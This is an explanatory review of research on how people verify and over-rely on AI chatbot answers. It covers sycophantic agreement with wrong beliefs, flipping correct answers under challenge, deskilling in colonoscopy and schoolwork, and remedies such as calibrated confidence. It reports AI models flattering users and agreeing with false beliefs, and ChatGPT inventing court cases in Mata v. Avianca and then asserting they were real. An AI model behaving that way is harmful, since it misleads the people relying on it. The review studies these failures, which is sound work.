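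This question would be a good check if models kept their right answers and corrected their wrong ones, but they differ a lot in how well they do this. In tests described in *Certainty robustness* (2026), the question led Gemini 3 Pro to correct seven wrong answers and change two right ones to wrong ones, which raised its total from 169 to 174. Another model corrected six wrong answers but changed 72 right ones, and its total fell from 133 to 67. Most users don't know which of these patterns their model follows, so they can't tell whether a changed answer is more likely to be a correction or a mistake.

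*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual answers, found that challenges containing no new information made models drop right answers, and that neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrected wrong ones.

In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers gave models plausible arguments for wrong answers. The models gave up correct answers more readily in professional law, security studies and moral disputes than in mathematics. Users can often recompute a mathematical answer, so arguing with the model seems to be least reliable as a check in subjects where they have fewer alternatives.

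### Why agreement is weak confirmation

People also ask models to confirm what they already believe. The reply is worth little if the model tends to side with whatever view the user expresses, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests of seven model families in which users made remarks such as "I believe the answer is X". When the belief was wrong, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

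Suppose Emma is 70% sure of something, and a model agrees with 95% of right beliefs and 63.7% of wrong ones. Its agreement should raise her confidence only to 78%. If the model agreed with just 10% of wrong beliefs, the same reply would justify 96% confidence. Emma can't tell from the reply alone how often the model agrees with wrong beliefs, so if she assumes 10% when the rate is 63.7%, she will be 18 points too sure.

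Emma can reduce the problem by asking the question without giving her own answer. *Not One Belief* reports that when a user disagrees with a short factual answer and names another, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the named answer. Leaving out her answer should therefore remove most of the pressure on the model to agree, but it won't correct the model's own mistakes.

Batista and Griffiths show that a model can mislead people even with true examples. They used a variant of a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two.

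Suppose Emma makes that guess and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. Her rule always produces triples like this, while picking even numbers at random might produce one only one time in 50. She therefore multiplies the odds of her rule against the broader one by 50, and by 50 again when she sees 20-22-24. But if the chatbot picked those examples to fit her guess, it would have offered them under either rule, so she shouldn't change the odds.

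Emma's only mistake is to assume that the examples are typical. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this for people who reason perfectly but don't know that the examples match their guesses. An example leaves these people's average belief in each possible rule unchanged, so as a group they get no closer to the truth, but each person grows surer of the rule she guessed.

In one experiment, 557 people each saw three number triples, starting with 2-4-6. After each triple, they stated a rule and how likely they thought it was to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the other two triples, with different instructions for different groups.

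| What the chatbot did | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as usual | 5.9% |

People with the ordinary chatbot rarely found the rule, and their confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot instructed to please them. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and random examples is much too large to be chance. But a tendency to please may not explain it, since people did no worse with the chatbot that praised them. An ordinary chatbot may just continue 2-4-6 with similar numbers. Either way, the user takes examples that were bound to fit her guess as evidence for it.

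*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of a more extreme case, in which the chatbot picks whatever statement, true or false, will most increase the user's belief in the view she just expressed. Even a perfectly rational user can become almost certain of something false if she thinks the chatbot is impartial.

### Mata v. Avianca

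Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had filed it too late. In March 2023, Mata's lawyers answered with a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who researched and wrote the document, did try to check it. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of a decision called *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and wondered whether it was unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before the March filing or before a later one in April, but he knew he couldn't find the decision before he gave the court its supposed text.

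His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document after reading it for style. LoDuca looked up none of the cases, because he trusted someone he had worked with for more than 25 years. His signature made it look as if two lawyers had checked the citations.

Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court also searched, couldn't find several of them, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. According to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Mata's lawyers got assurances from ChatGPT that the cases "indeed exist" and were in well-known legal databases. They then submitted excerpts.

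The excerpt of *Varghese* named three real judges and gave a docket number and a citation that belonged to other cases. It began as a claim over one man's death, then described a different man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued the decision confirmed it was fake.

Schwartz got reassurance when he asked ChatGPT about the cases, but looking for them anywhere else gave a clear warning. He got that warning too and attributed it to a problem with his search. A check can't help someone who explains away every result, so it is worth deciding beforehand what result would mean giving up the answer.

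Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using AI for legal research. He objected that the lawyers had filed the cases without checking that they were real, and had stood by the cases after others questioned them. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that he imposed a $5,000 penalty. He also ordered the lawyers to write to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion.

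### When a check pays

Checks take time and money, so it makes no sense to check everything. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and acting on it if it is wrong would cost L. A check costs c and catches an error with probability d. Without the check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With it, the person pays c and suffers only from the errors that the check misses, which comes to c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The check lowers the total when

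(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the loss the check is expected to prevent. The table shows what happens when a check costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs $500.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected saving | Saving minus the cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $40 | $30 |
| 95% | $20 | $10 |
| 97.5% | $10 | $0 |
| 99% | $4 | −$6 |

A user who thinks an answer is 99% likely to be right, when the real figure is 95%, will skip a check worth making and lose $10 on average each time. Someone who assumes an error is impossible, as Schwartz did with invented cases, will never think a check is worth its cost.

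People rarely know p or d precisely, but they often have a fair idea of L and c, which can differ enormously between questions. Looking up a restaurant's opening hours and looking up a drug dose may each take two minutes, but a mistake about the dose could do far more harm.

It also helps to know which answers to doubt. Suppose 100 answers are right 95% of the time on average. A person who can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong should check them all, for a net gain of $1,000. If she can tell that 20 of them are right only 79% of the time and the other 80 are right 99% of the time, she can check just the 20, for a net gain of $1,480.

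An answer that passes this check is about 99% likely to be right, so a second check at the same price would cost more than it saved, even if it were completely independent of the first.

The rule assumes that a check never makes anyone reject a right answer, but asking a model "are you sure?" can. The less steady model in *Certainty robustness* abandoned 54% of its right answers when asked. Suppose giving up a right answer also costs $500, and the model's answers are right 95% of the time. A user who accepted its changed answers would lose an average of $257 per question by giving up right ones, and would avoid at most $25 in losses from errors. She would be much better off not asking, even though asking is free.

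### What records of conversations show

A user can open a source only if the model gives her one. Of the 489,283 recorded exchanges Biswas and Lin examined, 368,644 qualified for analysis because the user had responded to something checkable. In those exchanges, 31.9% of the model's answers invoked an outside authority such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% gave a web address.

Both figures are rough. A program flagged the appeals to authority by their wording, and a person who reviewed about 20 of them agreed with two-thirds. Correcting for this lowers the share with appeals to authority to about 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address. The records also leave out some links that users may have seen.

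Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of qualifying exchanges. This figure includes any request for the model to confirm its answer, such as "are you sure?", which is the least independent kind of check. It also includes replies that propose a different answer, which a user might send after looking it up elsewhere. The figure could therefore be higher or lower than the share of exchanges in which users verified the answer, and the records can't show whether users' doubts were justified.

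Conversations also varied widely around this average. In the most skeptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those about technical help, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users can see at once that something is wrong when a program won't run, whereas a paragraph containing a false claim can still read well.

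### When the adviser belongs to an organization

Airlines, hospitals and employers now offer chatbots, and people may assume that the organization has already checked the answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people handle these systems' errors. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

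Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that studies often conflate: skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification, and reliance. They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. This matters because someone can try to verify an answer, fail, and still rely on it, as Schwartz did after searching for *Varghese*.

The review covers 18 studies, most of them about other kinds of AI advice because field studies of organizations' own chatbots are rare. Nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. When one of these studies finds that people relied less on wrong answers, we often can't tell whether they became suspicious, checked more often or got better at checking. None of the studies compared topics with different risks, so they can't show whether people check a chatbot's answer about a refund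 less carefully than one about a medicine. Blanchard and colleagues also found no good evidence on whether people scrutinize an organization's chatbot less than an ordinary search engine.

A study by Bean and colleagues shows that organizations can't establish how safe a language model is as an adviser by testing the model alone. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and let some of them consult a language model. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% and did no better than people using their usual resources.

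The review also cites a public database that listed 1,434 court cases with AI-invented material by May 2026. These cases show that invented citations kept reaching courts long after Mata's lawyers became a widely known warning. The database includes only cases that somebody noticed, so we can't use it to estimate what share of lawyers who use AI fail to check its output.

### Behavior that goes with missed errors

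Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in what people do on screen. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and defend them. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of these errors that ended up in a person's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot.

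A program grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers kept the groups that went with unusually high or low overreliance.

| Activity | People who kept fewer errors | People who kept more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | Read the instructions or article before asking | No such pattern |
| Copying from the chatbot | One to three times a minute, often with edits | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
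| Ranking the items | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked on their own | Went back to the chatbot for each item |
| Editing the summary | Changed particular words and phrases | Pasted long passages with little change |
| Having doubts | No such pattern | Paused, questioned the chatbot and accepted its reply |

People in the last row were suspicious, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with it until "it convinced me". Only nine people did this, and the study's design partly determined the outcome, since the chatbot had instructions to stick to its mistakes. A model without such instructions might have admitted the error.

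These patterns are clues to who misses errors, but Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict it. They began with 154 groups of activities and found a clear link with overreliance in 18. Copying less may not itself improve accuracy. People who know the subject may copy less because they can write the answer themselves, and the 15-minute limit may have pushed others to copy text they would otherwise have read.

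### Does checking more lead to better decisions?

Yazan and colleagues measured checking more directly, using a browser extension to record which pages people opened during an experiment with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions and was free to question the chatbot, use other AI tools, and search the web.

Checking was mostly a personal habit. On ordinary websites, 82 people checked all six answers and 63 checked none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources. Nobody could easily tell which answers needed checking, and people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

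The researchers also varied the chatbot's style. Half of the participants saw answers that began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, while the others saw the same information in a neutral style. The warm style had no reliable effect on how often people checked, but it roughly doubled their odds of choosing the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong. The researchers cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues that fits this result. In it, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

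The figures from Yazan and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect on whether people accepted right answers as on whether they accepted wrong ones, and the effect for right answers only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. Warmth had no reliable effect on the share of questions people got right.

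People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, while people who opened more ordinary websites were not, and the researchers suggest checking answers with other AI tools. Two other results weaken the case for this advice. A person who consulted more AI tools than usual on a question was no more likely to get that question right, so the kind of people who use several tools may simply be more accurate. The link with accuracy was also clear only when the chatbot's answer was right, so other AI tools seem to have helped people accept good answers, with no reliable sign that they helped anyone catch bad ones.

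Knowing how chatbots work was more useful for catching errors than being suspicious of them. People who reported more familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they checked no more often. They may have been better at judging what they found. People who suspected a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

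The choice of questions probably explains why searching the web helped so little. For each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, and many web pages give the same answer because a 2006 study of elephants became more famous than a 2001 study of bottlenose dolphins. A participant could open several of these pages and feel that she had checked thoroughly, even though they all contained the same mistake. To catch it, she would have had to find both studies and compare their dates.

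## Retained independent reasoning

Catching the mistake about elephants took reasoning that neither the chatbot nor the search engine did for the participants. A person who relies on a model for months may keep the ability to reason like this, lose it or simply stop using it. Three tests show how much independent reasoning she has retained:

- Can she form a view before she sees the model's answer?
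- Can she explain the answer afterwards?
- Can she do the task without the model?

A person can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Suppose Ivan, Julia and Karl each ask a model whether to write "a big red car" or "a red big car". The model recommends the first and adds that size normally comes before color.

| | Formed a view first | Can explain the answer | Can do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
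| Ivan | Yes | No | No |
| Julia | No | Yes | No |
| Karl | No | No | Yes |

Ivan is learning English and had guessed "a red big car". He copies the correct phrase without reading the explanation. Julia is also learning English, but she asked before thinking about it. She can repeat the rule but still mixes up adjective order when she speaks. Karl grew up speaking English and asked out of habit. He doesn't know there is a rule, but he would have written the phrase correctly anyway.

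Forming a view first gives a person something to compare the model's answer with. Explaining the answer makes her go through its steps, and she may find one that fails. Working alone shows what she could do if the model were unavailable or wrong. Karl can still reason on his own, but he might have missed a wrong answer because he didn't stop to do so.

Most of the research concerns unaided performance, which is the easiest of the three to score. The scores are still easy to misread. Suppose two students each solve half of a set of problems. One practices alone and improves to 70%, while the other practices with a model and improves to 55%. The second student ends up 15 points behind the first but is still better than when she started, whereas a doctor who falls from 70% to 55% has lost skill. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure people beforehand and include a comparison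 group that doesn't use the model.

### A month of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study at the MIT Media Lab, tested whether talking to a chatbot teaches people to spot fake news. Sixty-seven people completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They then discussed the headlines with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

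Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so participants got unusually good advice.

Unaided accuracy did not improve between week 0 and week 4. It was 6.8 points lower at the start of the week 4 session, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and 15.3 points lower on the new items at the end, which chance is unlikely to explain. Nearly all of the larger drop came from fake items.

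The judgments at the start of each session are the better test of lasting skill, because people made them two weeks after their last conversation with the chatbot. There is no sign in them that people had learned anything, and it's unclear whether people had got worse. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may partly explain the larger drop at the end of the session. A rough calculation from their margins of error also suggests that the 8.5-point difference between the two declines could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that having just used the chatbot made people worse.

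The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. Participants might have gotten worse anyway, for example because they lost interest or the later items were harder. According to the abstract, AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities", but this design can't establish that.

Participants' own accounts are also inconclusive. One said they were "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. The researchers quote this remark twice, once as an example of growing skepticism towards AI and once as an example of growing dependence on it.

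### Taking the assistant away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people, randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar while solving fraction problems or answering questions about a text. For the fractions, the assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

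The table shows how people did on those last three problems. Cohen's d measures the gap in standard deviations, much like Hedges' g.

| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Cohen's d | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

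Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could solve three by copying from the assistant. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In Experiment 2, the researchers tested everyone before offering any help and based exclusions on that test, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

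Liu and colleagues also conclude that AI makes people give up sooner. People who had used the assistant skipped more problems in all three experiments, but in Experiment 2 the difference could be due to chance. Nobody's pay depended on getting answers right, so people who had just lost an easy source of answers had little reason to work hard on the last three problems.

Missed practice could explain these results at least as well as lost skill. Before the final test in Experiment 2, people without AI had worked through 11 problems by themselves, while 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. The test came immediately after those problems, so the experiments can't show whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

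In Experiment 2, participants who mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. Those who had the assistant but reported never using it solved 89%, while the group without AI solved 77%. Both groups had done the fractions by themselves, so much of that 12-point gap presumably came from differences that existed before the experiment.

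*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a larger experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the comparison group in math practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it.

People may not notice a gap between how well they perform with AI help and how well they perform alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), some people played a game first with AI help and then without it. Those who did better with help tended to do worse alone. After the unaided games, people who had received help rated their success higher than people who had never received it, although they did not perform reliably better.

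### Challenging the AI and feeling confident

In a study published by the American Psychological Association in April 2026, Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University, had 1,923 working adults use generative AI on ten simulated work tasks, such as planning and making decisions with ambiguous information. Across the tasks, 58% agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". People who modified, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence in their own reasoning than people who accepted them with little change. Many readers took the study as advice on how to preserve their judgment.

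Baldeo did not assign anyone to challenge the AI, so confidence could lead people to challenge it rather than the reverse. Experience could also lead to both, since senior workers overrode the AI more often and were more confident, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP. To show that challenging the AI increases confidence, a researcher would have to ask a random half of the participants to challenge its suggestions and then compare the confidence of the two halves.

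A press release from ID Quotient (2026), the company Baldeo runs, claims more than the study's design can support. It quotes her as saying that people who questioned and overrode AI were more confident in their own thinking "because of tool usage". AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* quotes the paper's more careful wording, that autonomy and authorship "may be shaped" by how people engage with the output.

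Even if challenging AI raised people's confidence, that wouldn't show that it improved their reasoning. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, participants overrated their scores whether or not they used ChatGPT.

### Colonoscopies with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from doctors using software that marks suspicious growths on a screen. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

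Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

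| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall seen in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. In a separate experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when the software was on.

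But at the same time, on January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but nobody can check because the records don't include how long they spent looking.

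Another reason for caution is that the detection rate with the software on was also lower than before AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would have lowered the rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues instead argue from the same figures that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

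The fall was largest at the centers that had started with the highest rates, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean. That might explain why rates fell more at some centers than at others, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell at all four. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to turn into cancer) found per examination hardly changed. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

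A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The lasting part of that gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

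The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian experts also gained nothing from the software while they had it, and perhaps paid it little attention. The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss, because its margin of error allows a drop of about 5 points among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. It also had no comparison group, and the inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden some harm.

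### Help that left people better on their own

Evidence that AI has improved people's later unaided work is thinner. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better examinations by themselves than doctors who learned without it. The software may have helped by pointing out growths the trainees would have missed, while they still did the searching themselves. However, the study used past records of only six doctors, so one or two talented people could have produced the result.

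In the game study, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had played with a standard AI assistant did not reliably do better alone. The exception was those who had explained their own reasoning to it on at least 40% of their turns. They later held 1.78 more discs per unaided game than people who had never had help, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. Nobody had told them to explain their reasoning, so they may have been better players to begin with.

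A randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues provides firmer evidence about tutoring, though it shows less harm rather than a gain. Some students used a version of GPT-4 that supported them step by step. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), this largely removed the harm that unrestricted GPT-4 did to students' later performance. The same paper mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI help improved performance at the time but had no detectable effect afterwards.

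The MIT conversations are weak evidence for the same conclusion. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions later spotted more fake items by themselves (correlation 0.29). But people who were asked how confident they were did worse afterwards (correlation −0.42), and it's hard to see why one kind of question should help and the other harm. The researchers tested up to 21 kinds of conversational move against three measures of accuracy, so about three correlations could have looked significant by chance.

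In the more promising cases, people kept looking, explaining or solving problems themselves while the AI responded. People who asked for finished answers generally did no better when they later worked without the AI, and often did worse.

### Does it matter if a skill disappears?

Few people mind that calculators have made them slow at long division. If a tool does a task at least as well as a person and is always available, losing the ability to do the task unaided seems harmless, and the time saved can go to other work. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study of the same title, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might put more effort into examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what she finds.

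Relying on a model can improve someone's overall accuracy even if the model isn't always available. Suppose Emma would be right 70% of the time if she had never used a model. Now she is right 90% of the time with one, but only 50% of the time without it because her skill has faded. She is still more accurate overall as long as the model is available for more than half of her questions. The loss of skill may also be limited to particular tasks. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports on a theoretical review suggesting that handing over mental tasks can erode specific learned skills, while basic cognitive abilities are probably more resilient.

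One reply is that people need the skill to catch the tool's mistakes. Clara raised her accuracy from the model's 90% to 95% by correcting half of its errors. If her skill faded until she caught only one error in ten, her accuracy would fall to 91%, 4 points lower, even with the model always available. Checking would also be less likely to be worth her time.

How much this matters depends on the model and on how well people use their skill. With a model that is right 99% of the time, Clara would lose only 0.4 points from the same decline in skill. The dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested were skilled, but they didn't use their skill well enough to do better than they would have by copying the model's answers.

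Another reply is that a person's own ability matters most on unfamiliar cases, which are also where tools fail. Helen's model was right on 95% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, while she was right on 70% of both. If she could recognize the one question in ten that was rare and answer it herself, she would be right 92.5% of the time overall. If her own accuracy faded to 45%, that would fall to 90%. The whole 2.5-point loss comes from the rare questions, where her accuracy drops by 25 points. A hospital might accept the overall loss but still object to the 25-point drop, because it affects the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

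One defense of reallocation is that only a few specialists need to keep the skill. This works if everyone else can tell when to call them, which takes some of the same knowledge. Van de Sande and colleagues accept part of this defense, but say reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

Learners may also need one skill to acquire another. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if she never has to work out a fraction by hand again. An adult who forgets how to do fractions has already used them to learn algebra.

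Finally, people value some reasoning for itself. A juror who votes for the right verdict because a model recommended it has not done what the court asked of her, however reliable the model is. Someone choosing a religion or writing a eulogy for her father may want the thinking to be her own, even if a model would do it better. This reason doesn't apply to long division, and people will disagree about where it does apply. Baldeo's participants seem to have made a similar distinction. UDLAP reports that they were most likely to hand over complex planning and trusted their own judgment more on questions about personal identity.

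## What helps people use a model's answers well

Karl could have written "a big red car" himself, but he asked a model without thinking. Researchers have tried to get people like him to stop and think at the right moments by showing them how sure the model is, letting it decline to answer, explaining its doubts, asking people for their own answer first, and adding links to sources.

Any of these remedies can look successful because people follow less wrong advice, even if they also follow less right advice. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. A remedy that changes these figures to 80% and 40% has made them better at telling right advice from wrong, but one that changes them to 60% and 40% has only made them more cautious.

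### Better judgment or just more caution

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three remedies in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the law-school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two photographed jars. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that varied at random in quality, and answered again.

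One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers only the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
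|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three remedies. With highlighting, they also followed right advice less often, by 14 percentage points, so most of its effect was to make people more cautious about advice in general. The reminder was the only remedy that reliably improved the ratio between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

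That success may be luck, because Bo and colleagues compared the ratios twelve times. They tested three remedies on two tasks and defined "following" in three ways for the jars. One result in twelve could easily pass the usual threshold for statistical significance even if no remedy worked. The reminder did not reliably improve the ratio on the jars, and none of the remedies reliably changed how many logic questions people got right. Bo and colleagues also expect people would learn to ignore a reminder they saw every day.

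The caution was clearer with the jars, where the fourth group saw the model's calculation without its last step. The share of people who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when moving would have helped them, and from 85% to 57% when it would not. People in this group also took much longer over the advice, and all three remedies made people rate the advice as less helpful.

Caution can still pay if the model is wrong often enough. Suppose a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the model is right in a share r of such disagreements. If the rates in the table applied, highlighting would cost 14 right answers per 100 disagreements in which the model was right, and save 18 per 100 in which it was wrong. It would raise accuracy only if

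14r < 18(1 − r)

which means that r must be below about 56%. In the study of dermatology physicians, the system was right in 78% of the cases where only one side was. At that rate, highlighting would cost about 11 right answers per 100 disagreements and save only 4.

### Confidence scores that match accuracy

People who see only a model's answer treat doubtful answers much like good ones. A confidence score next to each answer could help them decide which to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system whose confidence scores were sometimes well calibrated and sometimes not.

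Well-calibrated scores raised the accuracy of people's decisions by 20%, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.23. The decimal limits suggest that this is a gain of 20 percentage points (for example, from 50% to 70%) rather than a relative increase of 20% (from 50% to 60%). Badly calibrated scores raised accuracy by only 2%, which could be due to chance.

Badly calibrated scores led people to accept wrong recommendations when the score was high and reject right ones when it was low. If the advice was equally good with well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores, the difference in accuracy means that well-calibrated scores helped people choose when to follow it, which is an improvement in discrimination.

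To help people judge a model's answers, its confidence scores have to be calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They were higher for right answers when Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's wording to its internal probability.

Showing people a chatbot's stated confidence can do harm, as it did when Sun and colleagues showed people models' inflated figures. A developer could correct the figures first by fitting a line that relates stated confidence to accuracy, as Sun and colleagues did. This requires collecting many questions with known answers, and the correction may fail when users ask about other topics.

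### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong can help even someone who accepts its answers uncritically. Suppose David copies a model that would get 80 of 100 questions right. The model now declines 20 of those questions, of which it would have gotten only 5 right. Of the 80 answers it still gives, 75 are right, or 94%. David is no better at judging answers, but he now copies 5 wrong ones instead of 20. He has to answer the other 20 questions himself, and he comes out ahead if he gets more than 5 right.

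Having a model withhold some answers helps only if people still listen to the answers it does give. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment on personal finance, analyzing eight decisions by each of 455 people. For some participants, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the decisions. It gave everyone advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option it recommended.

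People who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted 53.3% of this advice if the AI had sometimes declined to advise, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted 68.1% if it had sometimes declined and 73.4% if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

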